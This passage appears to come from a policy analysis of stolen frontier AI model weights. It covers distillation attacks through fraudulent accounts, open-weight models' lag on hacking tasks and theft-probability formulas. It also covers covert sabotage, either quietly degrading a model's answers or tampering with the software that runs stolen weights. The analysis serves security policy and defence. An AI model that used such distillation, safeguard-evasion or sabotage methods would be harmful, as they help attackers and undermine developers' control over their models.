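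The agencies write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", without accusing Beijing of ordering them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web.

The answers are cheap. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer had 2,000 tokens and the price was $25 per million tokens, 16 million answers would cost $800,000, or $80,000 at a tenth of the price.

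Training a model on the outputs costs more. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train Kimi K2.5. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, so 1,000 of them would need five and a half months. At $2 per chip per hour, the rate for Hyperstack's run, that would cost about $8 million, not counting failed experiments or salaries. A distiller can save much of this by starting from an open-weight model, but it still needs people who know how to train one.

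Distillation is probably least useful for the capabilities that spy services want most. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which the September advisory says Moonshot trained partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any program, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

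The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so a paying customer would not have got the same help from those models. The safeguards are also a likely reason for the gap, because a distiller can collect only the answers that the developer allows. A thief with the weights can remove the safeguards. Moonshot may also have had little interest in teaching its model to attack browsers.

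Developers can also make distillation harder. The advisory recommends that companies quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. Distillation also requires the ability to query the model. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that it did not offer to the public, Lohn told the commission that China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do.

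Companies have been caught distilling, but the penalties have been light. Lohn says it is uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage cover the practice, and LawAI, a legal research institute, questions the common assumption that it is theft. A state that wants a good general model and can train one would lose little by trying distillation first.

### Waiting for a free model

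In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about three months for October 2025.

The four-month figure may understate the gap. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

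Later estimates are mostly close to Epoch's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated a lag of 4.4 months in September from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months because of a chip shortage and stronger defences against distillation.

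Open models are further behind on hacking, which matters more to a rival service. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model for hacking, was "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer figure, for GLM-5.3 in October.

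Stolen weights lose their lead as free models catch up. Let *L* be the lag of open-weight models, *g* the age of the stolen model when the thief state took it (counted from its release), and *t* the time the rival needs to copy it from the thief state. When the rival finally has the model, it is ahead of the free ones by

lead = L − (g + t)

If the thief took the model a month after its release and the rival needed another six months to get the copy, the rival would have it seven months after release. Free models that lag by four months would have passed it three months earlier. If they lag by seven months on hacking, they would catch up just as the rival got the copy, and the rival would only break even. If the thief instead took the model three months before its release (*g* = −3), the rival would have a better hacking tool than the free models for four months.

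A second theft is therefore worth the effort mainly if the rival already has access to the network that holds the copy, or if the developer never releases the model. But the lag is an average, and open models may take much longer to match some skills.

| Route | What the rival needs | Cost | Delay | Quality | Risk of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal from the developer | A way into a known company | Perhaps $10 million for a leading service | Months, unless already inside | Exact weights, perhaps without the software | Moderate; may bring charges and sanctions |
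| Steal from the thief state | Knowledge of the copy and a way into a guarded network | Similar, or much less if already inside | The first theft's delay plus the rival's own | Exact or altered weights, perhaps with working software | Moderate; informants at risk, public complaint unlikely |
| Distillation | Many accounts, accelerators and a training team | Little for answers, millions for training | Weeks or months after release | Below the original, especially where the developer blocks answers | High, with few penalties so far |
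| Open-weight model | A download and a few servers | Only the cost of running it | About three to seven months | That of an older closed model | Almost none |

The costs and risks of the two thefts in this table are rough judgments.

### What a second holder adds

Some rivals will try to steal the weights anyway, and for them the second copy is an extra opportunity. The earlier calculation for two holders can be written as a general formula, where *a* is the rival's chance of getting the weights from the developer in a given year and *b* its chance of getting them from the thief state:

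P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a rival has, for illustration, a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights from the developer and a 20 per cent chance of stealing them from the thief state, its total chance of getting them is 1 − (0.95 × 0.8), or 24 per cent. Without the thief state's copy, it would be 5 per cent. The formula assumes that the two attempts are independent, but the total changes little if they aren't. It would be 20 per cent if the rival could succeed against the developer only when it also succeeded against the thief state, and 25 per cent if it could never succeed at both.

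The developer's risk, *a*, may also change after the theft. Suppose the developer, alarmed by the loss, cuts *a* from 15 per cent to 5. If *b* is 20 per cent, the total still rises from 15 to 24 per cent. It falls below 15 only if *b* is less than about 10.5 per cent. A theft can therefore leave the weights safer overall only if the developer improves its security a lot and the thief state guards its copy well.

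Is it realistic to put *b* at four times *a*? It helps to split *b* into three steps:

b = k × e × m

where *k* is the chance that the rival learns the copy exists and where it is, *e* the chance that it then gets in, and *m* the chance that it gets the file out. Half, half and 80 per cent give the 20 per cent above. For the developer *k* is practically 1, since everybody knows that OpenAI has OpenAI's weights. If a rival has only a one-in-four chance of hearing about the thief state's copy, the other two steps together have to be four times as easy there just to make the two holders equal.

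*b* is most likely to exceed *a* when the rival was already inside the thief state's networks. The NSA had access to one Chinese command server for up to 21 months, and it didn't need to know in advance what would pass through. An intelligence service with similar access to the right data centre could come across the weights by chance. Theft also becomes easier if the thief state gives copies to several ministries or firms, because the rival needs only one of them.

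The developer's own security improvements can also lead a rival to choose the thief's copy, but the developer has to know about the theft first. In the past cases, victims often took months or years to find out. Until then, the developer may leave open the flaw that let the thief state in, and a rival that finds it can use it too. If the developer does find out and its government accuses the thief state, that state has a reason to tighten its own security at the same time.

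If the state keeps the model on two servers with a few dozen staff, *b* is probably smaller than *a*. The rival may never learn that the site exists, and it would have to get a person or a device across an air gap. The developer, by contrast, has to run the model for customers in many internet-connected data centres, and it hires openly from many countries. Twenty per cent would be a pessimistic guess for such a small site and a more reasonable one for a model used across a government.

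### Who would want a second copy?

A state with few accelerators would gain the most from stolen weights, relative to what it could build itself. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, and that the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They conclude that other countries can realistically run models on their own machines but cannot train them at the leaders' pace. Stolen weights would suit these countries because a few servers can run them.

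Many such states have weak intelligence services, but North Korea is an exception. In August 2023 the security company SentinelOne reported that North Korean hackers had broken into NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian missile maker, even though Russia is one of North Korea's few friends. If Russia had stolen a frontier model, North Korea might be among the first to look for it. But North Korea can download Kimi K3 for free, so the stolen model would have to be much better to justify angering a patron.

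Allies of the developer's country have had a newer reason to want a stolen copy since June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. Fable 5 was on sale in September, according to CyberScoop, but an ally that depended on such a model might still want a copy that Washington could not switch off.

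A US ally caught breaking into OpenAI would seriously harm its relations with the United States. If it were caught in a Chinese data centre instead, it would look helpful to the United States, at least until it emerged that the ally had taken the stolen model. This makes the thief's copy more attractive to an ally than to most other rivals. For ordinary use, an ally still has better options, since it could not openly give a stolen model to its hospitals or banks. It can buy access, negotiate guaranteed continued access, or keep an open-weight model in reserve, all of which Woodward and Rogoyski recommend.

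Criminal groups have the least reason to go after the thief's copy. They are at level 3 on RAND's scale, too weak to break into a well-guarded state network, and free models already do much of what they want. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that these models are cheap to run and their safeguards are easy to get around. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

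Criminals might still get the weights if an official in the thief state offered to sell them. The criminals would then be more likely to resell the file than to use it, because a few states would pay far more for it than a gang could earn from a slightly better hacking tool. Each buyer would be another holder who could lose the weights. A third holder who also had a 20 per cent chance of losing them would raise the total chance of a loss from 24 to 39 per cent.

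### What the victim's own service would want

An American intelligence service could ask the developer for the model, so inside the thief state it would look for what the developer cannot provide: proof of who took the weights, how the thieves got in, and what the state is doing with them. In the September advisory, the agencies named the six companies and many of the models those companies targeted, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns. A ministry memo ordering the theft, which is a far smaller file than the model, would fill that kind of gap.

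The service could also share what it finds so that other developers can protect themselves. Lohn wants the NSA's AI Security Center and its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center to exchange warnings with AI companies, and says the US government should stabilise and staff both centers for this. A description of the break-in would help a company more than the return of the stolen file, because the company still has the original.

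The service might want the weights themselves only if the thief state has retrained the model, because the new version could show what the state wanted it to do, such as find flaws in a particular American system. Even then, a set of the training examples would be smaller and easier to read.

Deleting the copy in use would do little to disrupt the thief state's work, because the state is likely to have a backup. One user started Kimi K3 from its files in 13 minutes, so a small cell with a spare copy could be working again the same day. Destroying the accelerators would do more damage in a country that cannot easily replace them. After either attack, the rival's intelligence service might no longer be able to read the ministries' questions and the model's answers.

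A quieter method is to make the model slightly worse, as the September advisory recommends doing against distillers. An intelligence service inside the thief state's networks could do something similar by tampering with the software that runs the weights. The state's engineers would have trouble recognising this as sabotage because they already expect some bad answers from an undocumented model they are running without the developer's help.
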